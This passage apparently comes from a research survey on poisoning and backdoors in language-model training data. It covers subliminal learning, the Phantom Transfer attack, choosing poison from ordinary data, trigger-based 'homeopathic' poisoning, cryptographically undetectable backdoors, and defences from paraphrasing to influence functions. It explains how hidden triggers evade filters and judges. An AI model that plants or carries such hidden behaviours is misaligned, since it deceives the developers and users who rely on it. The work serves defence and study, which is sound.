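Hartman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how detectable deletions can be. Let P be the distribution of clean traces and Q the distribution of traces with k stretches deleted, both of the same length. Their measure of detectability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) over altered traces. They show that

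D(Q‖P) ≤ k · m · log(1/γ)

The proof assumes that each token depends only on the m tokens before it. A deletion can then disturb at most the next m tokens, since later ones have their full original context. The proof also assumes that every token in a fixed vocabulary has a probability of at least γ at every point, so each disturbed token adds at most log(1/γ). The bound is therefore the number of deletions times m times log(1/γ). The measured perplexities fit this pattern loosely, as every five deletions after the first five multiplied perplexity by 1.16 to 1.19.

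Neither assumption describes a real language model well. Models can use information from thousands of tokens back, so m may be as long as the trace. Hartman and colleagues suggest that sampling only from the most likely tokens guarantees a minimum probability, but the theorem requires the same set of tokens at every point, and the most likely tokens change from one point to the next. The formula above also assumes that the places to delete are fixed in advance. TARS chooses them based on the trace, which adds a potentially large term for how much the choice depends on the trace.

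Even if the assumptions held, the bound would be too loose to show that an altered trace is hard to detect. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, γ is at most 1/100,000, so log(1/γ) is at least 11.5. The bound is therefore at least 11.5 even when one deletion disturbs only one token, and a divergence that large is compatible with a total variation distance of almost 1.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the trace or of the deleted stretches, so under these assumptions a longer trace doesn't raise the limit on what even the best test can detect.

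## Poison carried by the dataset and not by any one trace

Altered traces that are hard to detect one at a time can be easier to detect when thousands are examined together. This matters because in some attacks no single trace contains anything a reader could object to. The attacker may give every sample a tendency too slight to notice, or may only choose which unaltered samples to include.

Suppose a teacher starts the last step of its traces with the word "Check" half the time, and a hidden instruction raises this to 55%. For a single trace, the total variation distance due to this word is 0.05, which is too small to help a defender. In 10,000 traces, the word would appear in that position about 5,500 times instead of 5,000, an excess of ten standard errors.

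If an attacker keeps only the tenth of a clean collection that scores highest on some secret measure, every remaining trace is still clean. Each is ten times as probable as it was in the original collection, and the total variation distance between the two collections is 0.9. Anyone who knew the measure would notice the selection at once, but a defender who doesn't know it sees only ordinary text.

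### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers. The resulting data contain no mention of cats, but a student trained on them sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in a small Qwen model.

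*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect occurs with code and chain-of-thought reasoning traces as well as with numbers. A teacher with a hidden trait could therefore solve the salt problem correctly and still pass the trait on. But much of the detailed follow-up work uses numbers, so its measurements may not hold for traces.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different initial parameters, and they gave a mathematical argument for why a shared start helps. In outline, suppose that teacher and student start from the same parameters and that a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. For any input x, this changes the teacher's output by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) records how the output responds to each parameter. If the student trains to match the teacher's output, its first small step is

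η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is the step size. The overlap (inner product) of this step with Δ is η‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore tends to move the student in the teacher's direction. If the student starts elsewhere, its matrix differs from the teacher's and the guarantee disappears.

A shared start helps but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small Pythia models on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They counted the students that were more likely to name that animal than every control student was, and measured how much the probability had risen.

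| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models occurs but is weak. This limits attacks that poison public traces, because people often train a student from a different model family than the teacher's.

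To test what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in a set of sequences with one drawn at random from the teacher's overall number frequencies. The scrambled sequences kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Where frequencies carry most of the effect, a defender with clean sequences from the same model could find the poison by comparing how often each number appears. In earlier experiments on chat models, similar scrambling removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models must lie in something less obvious than frequencies.

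### Choosing poison from ordinary data

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general mechanism, which doesn't need a teacher to write anything. Let s be an instruction that describes the planted behaviour, such as "always answer in Spanish". For a question q and a response r, they compute

Δ(q, r) = log p(r | s, q) − log p(r | q)

The score is positive if the instruction would have made this response more likely. Their main hypothesis, which they call log-linearity, is that a model's log-probabilities are approximately products of two vectors:

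log p(r | s, q) ≈ ⟨ψ(q, r), φ(s)⟩

One vector represents the question and response, the other represents the instruction, and each has roughly 10,000 entries. The score is the overlap between the sample's vector and a fixed direction v = φ(s) − φ(no instruction). Most samples are unrelated to the behaviour, but nearly all overlap slightly with v, either positively or negatively. Training on many samples with a small positive overlap pushes the student along v.

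Small tendencies can add up across samples. Suppose each sample's vector has length 1, an overlap of 0.05 with v, and an otherwise random direction. The sum of 100 such vectors extends 5 units along v and about 10 units in other directions, so the noise hides the behaviour. The sum of 10,000 extends 500 units along v and only about 100 in other directions.

The same account covers subliminal learning. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture about this work, points out that responses a model writes under an instruction tend to be more probable with the instruction than without it. These responses therefore overlap with v even if they are only numbers.

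*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) reports the main test, which used Tulu 2.5, a public collection that pairs a better and a worse response to each question. The researchers scored every pair with a small OLMo model, kept the top-scoring tenth, and removed samples directly related to the target behavior. Student models trained on the remaining samples brought up a chosen animal, answered in a language other than English despite the English-only data, or took on the persona of a despotic ruler. The selected data also produced such effects in students with other architectures.

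Selection may work less well on reasoning traces. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect it to be less effective on ordinary fine-tuning data, which is less varied and already pushes the student towards some other behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a version of selection for such data that keeps 150 of 50,000 samples, but the samples are general instructions rather than reasoning traces. Publishers routinely filter trace datasets, though, so heavy filtering would not arouse suspicion.

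### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* turns subliminal learning into an attack on an ordinary instruction dataset. A teacher model instructed to love a target writes very short answers to about 52,000 everyday requests, and the attackers discard every answer that hints at the target. The remaining data looks like it was made to train a model to be brief. For example, when asked what an API is, the pro-British teacher answers "A software intermediary." The samples are short answers rather than reasoning traces, and all of them come from the biased teacher unless stated otherwise.

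The targets in the main experiments were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers trained four students on data from two teachers and asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. On average, 51% of answers named the target, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data. The attack worked across model families, so it doesn't depend on shared initial parameters. But it failed fairly often. A pro-Stalin dataset written by GPT-4.1 had almost no effect, and in a separate test with 30 public figures, the rate at which the largest student named the target rose by at least 10 percentage points for only 11 of them.

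One of the main filters, based on word frequency, flagged 4.1% to 5.4% of the poisoned samples and 3.6% of the clean ones. An LLM judge with no special knowledge of the attack flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of the poisoned samples, and one given a full description of it flagged 1.4% to 5.8%. The judge missed so many partly because the attackers had already used the same model to discard every answer in which it detected any favourable sentiment.

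Paraphrasing was the best of the main defences. A language model rewrote every answer, which should destroy any signal that depends on exact wording. The average attack success rate was 36% afterwards, compared with 56% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. Some of the signal must therefore survive rewording. It could lie in the content, such as which three items a teacher lists when any three would do. Paraphrasing would do more harm to reasoning traces, since Ma and colleagues found that it made their students worse at mathematics.

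The table shows the attack success rates for one student, GPT-4.1 Mini, after each of several defences.

| Defence | UK | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 36% | 59% | 78% | 66% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 65% | 78% | 72% |
| Isolation forest | 32% | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 57% | 82% | 56% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
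| Paraphrasing | 52% | 22% | 24% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 36% | 0% | 56% | 34% |

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and the isolation forest were unlikely to work here. They find samples that differ from a clean majority, and this dataset has no clean samples. They also took general-purpose text embeddings as input, whereas spectral signatures rely on a model that has trained on the poison and learned to amplify it. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that they would fail on datasets in which only a few samples are poisoned.

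The strength of the attack depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, that the number of poisoned samples needed was nearly constant. Dependence on the share helps the defender because the poison becomes easier to detect as the dataset grows. If 40% of the samples are poisoned and each shifts some score by only 0.1 standard deviations, the average score moves by 2.8 standard errors in a dataset of 5,000 and by 8.9 in one of 50,000.

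The student named the target more than half the time with 5,000 open-ended requests, but less than 20% of the time with 5,000 moderately open-ended ones. Open-ended requests leave the teacher more choices that its preference can affect. Mathematics questions have fixed answers, but a trace of several thousand tokens leaves many choices of wording and method open, so it is hard to predict how well the attack would work on traces.

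### Auditing the model after training

A defender can also train the student and then question it. This in effect tests the whole dataset, because training combines the evidence from all the samples. *Phantom Transfer* tried three kinds of audit on models with a planted preference for Reagan.

Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation, barely separated poisoned models from a clean one. On its 10-point scale for needing attention, the four poisoned students scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the clean model scored 6.4. Asking directly about favourite things and loyalties worked much better. A judge found something suspicious in every audit of the poisoned students and in 30% of the audits of the clean model. A third audit, in which the models completed sentences about their loyalties, gave mixed results. The clean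 model was always Gemma-3, so some of the differences may reflect the model family.

The researchers then built a version with a trigger, in which a mention of Reagan makes the student favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 samples were clean. Direct questioning now flagged the four students in 20%, 10%, 80% and 0% of audits, compared with 10% for the clean model. The questions don't mention Reagan, so they don't set off the backdoor. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to try many topics.

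### What a weak classifier can do with a whole dataset

One defence in *Phantom Transfer* is a classifier trained on labelled samples from five sources, one clean and four poisoned. Its accuracy was roughly 30% (an appendix gives 40%), compared with 20% for guessing. This makes it a poor filter for single samples, and the attack survived it for three of the four targets.

Over many samples, however, the same classifier is very informative. On 1,000 labelled samples, guessing would score 20% with a standard error of 1.3 points, so an accuracy of 30% is about eight standard errors above chance, and 40% is almost sixteen.

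The defender actually has to decide whether one unlabelled dataset is clean. For each source, we can compare how often the classifier assigns that source's label to samples from that source and to clean samples. With equal numbers from each source, the rate for the source's own samples averages 30% over the five sources. The rate for clean samples averages 20%, because the five labels together cover all clean samples. The gap therefore averages 10 points, and since it is zero for the clean source, it averages 12.5 points over the four poisoned ones. The total variation distance between clean and poisoned samples is therefore at least 0.125 on average. In a typical poisoned dataset of 1,000 samples, about 125 more samples would get the source's label than in a clean dataset, while random variation would be only about 13. Such a dataset is easy to tell from a clean one, even though its individual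 samples look much like clean ones.

The classifier may be detecting the effects of the attackers' own filter. To remove hints of Stalin, they discarded samples containing common words such as "order", "power" and "control". If one of these words occurs in 1 of every 1,000 clean samples, a clean dataset of 20,000 would contain it about 20 times, and the chance of it being absent would be about 1 in 500 million. The word-frequency filter could not detect such an absence because it looks only for words that are too common. The classifier was best at recognising the Stalin data, which was also the only case where filtering with it stopped the attack.

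All this requires matched reference data, which means clean answers from the same teacher model to the same kinds of questions, written under the same instructions apart from the hidden one. The researchers had this data because they made both versions. A defender usually has only the published dataset. Its publisher may not name the teacher or record the instructions and filters, and a commercial teacher may no longer be available. A rough match is not enough, because a different instruction about brevity, for instance, would change the answers far more than a hidden fondness for Reagan would.

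If the teacher is a known open model, a defender could have it answer 1,000 of the questions again and compare the new answers with the published ones. With 1,000 samples on each side, a 12.5-point gap is about seven standard errors. Regenerating that many reasoning traces would cost a small fraction of what the original dataset did, though the defender would still have to guess the publisher's instructions and filters. They would also have no labelled poison for training a classifier, but they could train one to tell published answers from regenerated ones on part of the data and test it on the rest.

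Even a clear difference between poisoned and clean datasets doesn't reveal what the poison teaches. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's average activations and gradients on 512 subliminal and 512 control samples. For datasets from a teacher that had only been given an instruction, neither comparison pointed to the hidden trait. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), some existing methods of preventing subliminal learning only work if the defender already knows the trait.

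SALVE, a method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), avoids both problems in some cases. It searches for the instruction that makes the dataset most probable. In theory, if a model wrote the data under one instruction, no other instruction fits the data better on average. SALVE first optimises a list of vectors that stands in for the instruction, then has the model put these vectors into words, and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. On 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a favourite animal, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal.

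SALVE needs no clean dataset, and its output is readable, so a defender could tell a harmless request for brevity from a hidden loyalty. It also recovered the planted traits from data that Hu and colleagues had selected using Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. These tests used number sequences and preference data. A trace dataset in which only 1% of the samples share a hidden instruction would be much harder for SALVE, because the best single instruction for the whole dataset would mostly describe the other 99%.

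### When clean data make the poison work

Mixing in clean data weakened Phantom Transfer, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where it strengthens the poison's effect, which they call homeopathic learning. In their main experiment, a Qwen model that had been told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

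Longer training does not explain the result, because the same 5,000 lists had no effect even when the student trained on them for as many steps as on the largest mixture. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 59% when 30% of them were poisoned.

Poisoning also works without subliminal signals. In another experiment, the poison consisted of 600 samples in which a user named Michael asks for a bird and gets one of 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. A student trained on these alone took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8% of replies to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 clean samples, in which other users get names from the same book that are still in use, the rate rose to 72%.

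Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. The student can attribute the trait to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, or to the trigger, the name Michael. Call the two weights w_task and w_trig. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean samples, training in effect minimises

n_p(w_task + w_trig − 1)² + k·n_c·w_task² + a·w_task² + c·w_trig²

The first term pulls the sum of the weights towards 1, because every poisoned sample contains both the task and the name. The second pulls the task's weight towards 0, because clean samples contain the task without the trait. The factor k, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones. The last two terms keep the student close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, since a name is a minor feature of a prompt and relying on it takes a bigger change.

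With only poisoned data, the cheapest solution is to attribute nearly everything to the task. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the name but not the task, so the trait doesn't appear. Clean samples rule out this solution and leave the name as the only explanation. Solving for its weight gives

w_trig = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + k·n_c))

With their illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with k = 1, the weight for 5,000 poisoned samples rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 clean samples. If the clean data are unrelated (k = 0), it stays at 0.03. This matches the experiment, where replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German. The model doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned samples sometimes works without clean data, as 50,000 did with a Gemma model.

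The regression also suggests why dilution weakened the standard version of Phantom Transfer. That version has no trigger, so clean samples contradict the poisoned ones.

None of these experiments used reasoning traces, but merged trace datasets provide the right conditions because they combine samples of the same kind from several sources. A developer could train a student on one source alone, find no backdoor, and then unknowingly introduce one by merging that source with clean traces.

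The clean samples also give the defender a matched reference inside the dataset, which is otherwise rare. Because the same model wrote the lists for Michael and for everyone else, a defender could compare the lists for each name with all the others. With 5,000 lists for Michael, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations in some score would be nearly five standard errors, enough to stand out in a search through 1,000 names. Tang and colleagues' results suggest number frequencies as a score to try.

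Clarke and colleagues propose the simpler precaution of removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before merging datasets. They haven't tested it as a defence, but when they removed the names from all samples, the German replies disappeared in all nine settings they tried. If the trigger is the subject of the questions, such as salt solutions, a developer can't remove it without removing the questions.

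## Arguments that no distributional test can work, and the replies

A subject such as salt solutions is still an ordinary feature of a dataset when an attacker uses it as a trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is true of triggers in general, and that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

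### The trigger as just another feature

Their argument concerns image classifiers and has three premises:

1. A model learns a backdoor the way it learns everything else, by picking up a link between some feature of the input and some output.
2. An attacker can choose a feature and a link that honest data might also contain.
3. The defender has no description of honest data precise enough to rule that link out.

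If all three hold, a defender has no grounds for flagging the planted link and sparing the natural ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues support the second premise with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. A dataset nobody has tampered with could also happen to contain more cats in hats than dogs in hats. In the second example, nobody tampers with the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph is enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", so an attacker can use the ball as a ready-made trigger.

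The third premise separates this problem from classical statistics. Statisticians who remove outliers usually assume something about the clean data, such as a roughly normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors, meaning ones nobody planted, in 56 downloaded models, with at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" could flip one text model's classification of 90% of film reviews. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an image model misclassify 94% of ImageNet's validation photographs. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315. The researchers trace most of these backdoors to the make-up of the training data.

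This is good evidence that planted and natural backdoors can behave alike, but weaker evidence that they look alike in a dataset. That is because the researchers found their triggers by searching trained models, and a trigger found this way may not match any identifiable feature of the training data.

For many defenders, the distinction between natural and planted backdoors hardly matters. A model that anyone can steer with one word is unsafe whether or not someone planted the weakness, and the same researchers report that retraining can remove the weaknesses they studied while reducing accuracy by less than 2%. The argument is a bigger problem for a defender who wants to prove tampering, since reporting a natural backdoor as tampering would be a false accusation.

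### From images to reasoning

A defender can know much more about clean traces than about clean photographs. If a known open model wrote the traces under known instructions, anyone can compute the probability it assigns to each trace, so the clean distribution is exactly defined.

Reasoning can also be right or wrong. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) make correctness part of their theory of backdoors in classifiers. They assume a true labeller h*, which gives the right label for every input. A trigger may change the input but not its true label, and a poisoned example carries a label that differs from the true one. In this theory, a trigger differs from an ordinary feature because the classifier learns a false link between the trigger and the label.

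Whether an attack can succeed then depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs on which a model could give arbitrary answers while staying right on all ordinary ones. An attacker uses this capacity to store a second rule alongside the correct one. Large language models presumably have a lot of it, so the theory offers them little protection. The theory's definition of poison is still useful.

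Something close to a true labeller exists for arithmetic, code and formal proofs. For example, a defender can show without reference data that a mixture is not always closer to its stronger ingredient, however many traces contain the claim that it is. But checking truth is not a distributional test, so this avoids the argument without refuting it.

It also misses a good deal of poison. The true labels don't expose the hats, because every picture with a hat really does show a cat. The same goes for a trace that recommends a real privacy service. A teacher's habitual errors are like the tennis ball. Nobody planted them, but an attacker who knows about them can use them.

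### Knowing the clean distribution is not enough

Suppose that the defender knows the clean distribution P exactly. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that even this does not make a universal detector possible. Their detector receives N training samples and a full description of P, and has to decide whether the samples are clean. It must have an error rate of at most α against every poisoned distribution Q whose total variation distance from P is at least 1 − β. Such a detector can exist only if

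N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/2α) )

where |X| is the number of possible samples. For an error rate of 25%, the right-hand side is about 0.83 · √(β|X|). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5000 possible traces of 1,000 tokens, so at β = 0.1 the defender would need more than 10^2499 of them. If the number of possible samples is infinite and β is above zero, no detector beats guessing.

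For example, suppose there are K possible clean traces, all equally likely, and an attacker secretly picks a random tenth of them and publishes N traces drawn from that tenth. The distance is again 0.9, but if N is much smaller than √K, the published collection will almost certainly contain no repeats. To someone who doesn't know which tenth the attacker picked, every set of N different traces is then as likely as it would be in a clean collection.

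Under the theorem, every detector misses some distribution, but it may be a different one for each detector, so the theorem does not prove that any single attack escapes them all. The theorem also covers poison that has no effect. A tenth chosen at random would teach a student nothing unusual, yet it counts as a backdoor under the theorem. Pichler and colleagues conclude only that detectors have to assume something about the attacker, and they acknowledge that some detectors work in specific settings. They also complain that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, with no report of false-alarm rates on clean ones.

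### Undetectable backdoors in model weights

Cryptographers have proved much stronger results about models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two kinds of theorem, one of which covers users who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a hidden signature check to any classifier. The altered model behaves differently from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, and nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input where the two differ. These backdoors can survive further training.

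The other kind holds even if users can inspect the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that transforms the input with random numbers before learning from it, and to networks with one hidden layer. The trainer replaces the random numbers with specially prepared ones.

A user with unlimited computing power could still find those backdoors. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove this possibility for networks that meet three conditions:

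- The first layer is a random matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Its entries come independently from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

For such networks, the total variation distance between an honest and a backdoored model, including all their weights, is at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, so no test can have a larger gap between its true and false positive rates. With 100 rows (m) and a million columns (n), √(m/n) is 0.01.

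The backdoor is a secret list z of plus and minus ones. Its owner can add z to any input and barely change the output. In a toy example, the first layer has the single row (0.9, −1.3, 0.6, −0.2). These numbers add up to zero, so adding z = (1, 1, 1, 1) to an input doesn't change the layer's output. The inputs (5, 2, 7, 1) and (6, 3, 8, 2) both give 5.9.

A model can have a powerful backdoor and still be statistically the same as an honest one. When the first layer uses a large random matrix, there are almost always lists of numbers that barely change its output, so an honest model has the same kind of weakness. Finding such a list is as hard as the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography, but a dishonest trainer already knows one because they pick it first and then draw a matrix to fit it. In one experiment with 10 rows and 100 columns, the planted list changed the first layer's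 output by about 10^−10, while the best list that three search methods found changed it by 0.03.

The guarantee is asymptotic, and it is weak for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrate their backdoor on pictures of clothing, using a first layer with 256 rows and 784 columns. For that layer √(m/n) is 0.57, and they leave the actual distance for future work. They also prove that a simple test, summing the squares of the matrix entries, has an advantage of order √(m/n), so the bound cannot be much lower.

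The attacker in all these theorems is a malicious trainer who hands over a finished model, not someone who poisons a dataset. Someone who downloads traces and fine-tunes a student supplies their own random numbers, which is close to one of the remedies Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. Their risk is that the model they start from already has a backdoor, in which case inspecting the traces would not help.

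### A limit on what undetectable poison can do

A dataset can only affect a student through training, and this limits an attacker who works with data alone. Let D be a clean dataset and D′ a poisoned one, both random, with a total variation distance of at most δ. Fix a trigger beforehand, and let f(d) be the probability that a student trained on dataset d shows the planted behaviour when it meets that trigger. Then

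Pr(success after D′) − Pr(success after D) = Σ_d f(d) · [Pr(D′ = d) − Pr(D = d)]

≤ Σ_d max(0, Pr(D′ = d) − Pr(D = d)) = TV(D, D′) ≤ δ

The second line holds because f(d) lies between 0 and 1. The attack's success rate is therefore at most δ higher than it would be after clean training. If δ is 0.05, the attacker gains at most five percentage points. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that no processing of data can make two distributions easier to tell apart. Bogdanov and colleagues use the same inequality to extend their argument from the first layer to the whole network.

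The result also implies that a successful attack must leave a statistical difference. The students in *Phantom Transfer* named the target about half the time after training on poisoned data and almost never after training on clean data, so the two datasets were at least 0.5 apart on average.

The limit on single traces is much looser. For independently drawn traces, a lemma by Pichler and colleagues implies that the distance between the datasets is at most m · TV(P, Q), where m is the expected number of poisoned traces. The invented textbook reached a success rate of 79% with 10 poisoned traces, so TV(P, Q) must have been at least 0.079. An attacker who spreads the same effect over 1,000 traces could in principle keep TV(P, Q) within 0.001, which is far too small for any per-trace test to detect.

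A similar limit applies to poison that is only computationally undetectable. If the attack works, training a student on a dataset and trying a known trigger on it is an efficient test that separates poisoned data from clean data. Hiding a backdoor cryptographically is therefore harder in data than in weights, because the student has to be able to learn the backdoor by ordinary training.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee et al., 2025) reaches a related conclusion for classifiers. Its test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the suspect data. For each picture, the test lists the plausible labels under each model and raises an alarm if the two lists have no label in common. If both datasets are clean and independent, the false alarm rate is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², where ε is the error allowed for each list,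 or 9.75% when ε is 5%. A successful trigger always raises the alarm, because the clean model's list excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned model's list contains only that label. The experiments included test pictures that already carried the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have.

### What the limit leaves open

The proof fixes the trigger before anyone draws the data, but an attacker can choose the two together, as the dishonest trainer does with the secret list. Suppose each of 1,000 phrases has a 0.1% chance of setting off some harmful behaviour by accident after clean training. If these accidents are independent, at least one phrase works in about 63% of clean students. An attacker could publish a clean dataset, train a copy of the student on it, and search that copy for a phrase that works. The distance between the published data and clean data would be zero, yet the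 attacker would have a trigger if the victim's student had the same accidental weakness.

Even so, poisoning cannot make a working phrase much more likely to exist than clean training does. The inequality also applies to the probability that at least one of the 1,000 phrases works, so poisoning at distance δ can raise that probability from 63% to at most 63% plus δ. The attacker does gain the advantage of knowing which phrase works.

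A more practical problem is that defenders see one dataset, while the distance is between two distributions. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that a defender may have neither the training data nor a clean model to compare with. A defender who estimates what is normal from the suspect data lets the attacker influence the estimate. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) found that outlier filters can be much weaker when the poison can influence them than when they are fitted to independent data.

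The proof also provides a test, which is to train a student and try the trigger, but the defender has to find the trigger first. A defender who suspects paid product placement can ask the student for recommendations in a few hundred categories. But if the trigger is a phrase of 20 words drawn from 10,000 common ones, there are 10^80 possibilities, too many to try.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

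Khaddaj and colleagues accept that a defender has to assume something, and they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. This assumption is hard for an attacker to violate. A stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

To define strength, they ask what happens when the training set contains exactly k examples with a feature φ. Let g_φ(k) be the model's average output on other examples with that feature, for instance how strongly it favours the label they carry. The strength is the effect of one more example:

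s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

Suppose a student names the invented textbook in 0%, 10%, 25% and 45% of replies after training on 0, 1, 2 and 3 traces that mention it. The strengths are the increases from each added trace, which are 10, 15 and 20 points. A common feature such as grass in a photograph has almost no strength, because one more picture of grass changes very little. A working backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because its success rate has to rise from near zero to a high value as they accumulate.

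The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates the effect of every example on every other:

1. Train a large number of models, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output on it from which other examples were in the training half. The weights form a table W with one row and one column per example.
3. Search for the group of examples that raise each other's outputs most, after a correction for examples that raise everyone's.
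4. Delete the examples that turn up most often in such groups, and train a new model on the rest.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the linear formulas are accurate and the backdoor is stronger than every other feature by a sufficient margin. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. A commercial solver took several days per attempt, so the researchers instead ran a fast approximate search 1,000 times for each group size.

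The table gives the accuracy on images with the trigger for three of the eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10. Low accuracy means the backdoor still works. ISPL is an earlier method that also relies on how training examples affect the model.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
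| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, simpler attack, 10% poisoned | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new strongest-feature method kept this accuracy between 83% and 85% in all eight settings, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points. ISPL did slightly better in six settings and worse in the other two, so the new method's main advantage is consistency. SPECTRE hardly helped against these three attacks, although it had almost eliminated a backdoor on the same image collection in its inventors' experiments.

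The assumption can fail when there is too much poison. In one setting, with 5% of the images poisoned, half the dataset contained more than enough poisoned images to plant the backdoor, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. The estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean images with a score of only 60.9, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, the score rose to 99.3. They could recognise and fix the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender, who wouldn't know this, would have to try several subset sizes.

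Compute is the main obstacle for reasoning traces. Each setting required 100,000 trained models. These were small image classifiers, but if fine-tuning a language model on half a trace dataset took one hour, 100,000 runs would take one machine more than 11 years. Approximations that need less compute might help, but it is unclear whether the poison would be the strongest feature. Traces that mention the same textbook should reinforce each other, but so should traces in the same language, or crossword solutions in a mathematics dataset.

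Homeopathic learning raises a further doubt about distributional tests, because the poison works only when clean data is present. Clarke and colleagues conclude that judging examples in isolation can underestimate what a model learns from a dataset. Training on random halves should handle this better than scoring examples one by one, because each half preserves the mixture. In their regression model, with illustrative values, halving both the 5,000 poisoned and the 100,000 clean samples lowers the weight on the trigger only from 0.76 to 0.61.

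### Tracing a behaviour back to its samples

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example without any retraining. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, they measure how a chosen output f would change if one example x counted slightly more in training. The standard approximation is

influence of x on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, θ)

Here ℓ is the training loss on x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters θ. The matrix H describes how the total loss curves around the trained model. If f is the probability of recommending a certain product, the examples with the highest scores did the most to cause the recommendation. The poison need not look unusual, because the scores measure each example's effect on f.

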